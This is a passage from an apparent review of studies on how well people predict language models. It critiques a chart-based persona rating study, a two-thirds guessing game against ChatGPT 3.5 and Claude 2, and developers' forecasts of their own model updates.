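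In the second session, some participants saw a chart of the scores, and their ratings moved closer to those scores. For the ratings before the chat, the chart showed the same numbers the researchers used as the answer key, and they treat this part mainly as a check that people understood the display. The later ratings required more judgment because participants had to combine what they had seen over a whole conversation. Those ratings improved by about a third of a standard deviation on average. This improvement shows that people can use the chart to estimate the scores, but not that the chart helps them predict what the chatbot will say.

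The paper also gives an average error of 0.33 for everyone who saw a chart, which is hard to reconcile with its other results. If the average error without a chart was still about 0.65, a drop to 0.33 could equal a third of a standard deviation only if the standard deviation were about 0.9. The highest error the paper reports is 1.2, and errors between 0 and 1.2 can't vary that much. The 0.33 figure should not be quoted as people's accuracy until the authors explain it.

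The finding that role-playing chatbots are harder to predict comes from comparing just two sets of instructions, one for a role-playing chatbot and one for a chatbot that doesn't role-play. With 246 people, the study can show convincingly that these two chatbots differ in how predictable they are, but another pair could give the opposite result.

Both studies could have tested predictions of behavior by having several readers rate the chatbots' replies on the same sliders, without seeing the predictions. The average of those ratings would have been a suitable answer key, and comparing it with the activation scores would have shown how often the two agree. Until someone does this, an error of 0.6 or 0.7 measures how far people's predicted ratings are from an internal measurement and is only weak evidence of how well people predict what a chatbot will write.

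### Predicting moves in a game

In a game with several players, the best move depends on what the others choose, so people's beliefs about a model also affect their own moves.

Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a number-guessing game against other students and against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do the same, they all choose 0. The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against the two models, which both chose 50. The share of students who chose 0 rose from 4% against other students to 15% against the models.

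The paper concludes that the students expected the models to be more rational and more cooperative than people. This conclusion rests mainly on written explanations from the 11 students who chose 0 against the models. Six of them expected the models to reason their way to 0, and four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone would share the prize. These students were wrong about the models' moves, but they made up less than a sixth of the participants.

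The other students' beliefs might have been much more accurate. Someone who expects both models to choose b, and wants to hit the target exactly, should choose the number x for which

x = (2/3) × (2b + x) / 3, or x = 4b/7.

Students who didn't choose 0 picked 27 on average, the best choice for someone who expects both models to choose about 48, which is very close to the models' actual 50. But students' choices in this experiment are an unreliable guide to what they expected. When the researchers did ask for predictions, in a two-player version against other students, only 17 of the 72 students chose numbers that fitted their own predictions.

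Winning doesn't show that a student had accurate beliefs about the models either. Against two opponents who choose 50, every whole number from 0 to 49 wins. A student who picks 0 brings the average down to 33.3 and the target to 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. The students who were most wrong about the models therefore earned the same £3 as those who expected exactly 50.

Some of the difference between the two kinds of opponent may come from practice, because everyone played against people first. In the three sessions where students had already played several versions before the matching game against people, the gap shrank from six points to four and was no longer statistically significant. The increase in zeros was still visible in those sessions, though the evidence was weaker.

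The models' choice of 50 is also a weak basis for scoring predictions, because each model replied only once, to one prompt. That prompt described the other players as anonymous, but the students knew they were playing against language models. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models' choices in games as systematic but sensitive to the setting, its description and the instructions. A model told that it was playing against another model and a student might have picked a different number.

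The experiment gives some evidence that people play differently against language models, and it shows that a few participants greatly overestimated how strategically the two models would play. It doesn't measure how accurately people in general predict a model's moves. To measure that, the researchers would need to ask every participant which number each model will choose, pay for accurate predictions, and run the models many times with the same description of the game that participants see.

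### Developers and their own models

Isolated incidents can't show whether developers predict their models better than anyone else, as one might expect them to. For example, OpenAI believed its April 2025 update to GPT-4o would have subtle effects, and this forecast of the model's general behavior was wrong. The forecast is well known because it was wrong, since a company has little reason to publish an account of an update that behaved as expected. A list of such incidents would therefore have the same bias as a test made up only of a model's failures.

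A fair test would take a random sample of user requests and ask the developers to predict the new version's answers before anyone runs it on those requests. Ordinary users would make predictions for the same requests, to show how much the developers' knowledge helps. A useful baseline would be to predict that the new version will give the same answers as the previous one. Developers who can't beat that baseline may know their product well but be unable to predict how their latest changes will affect it.
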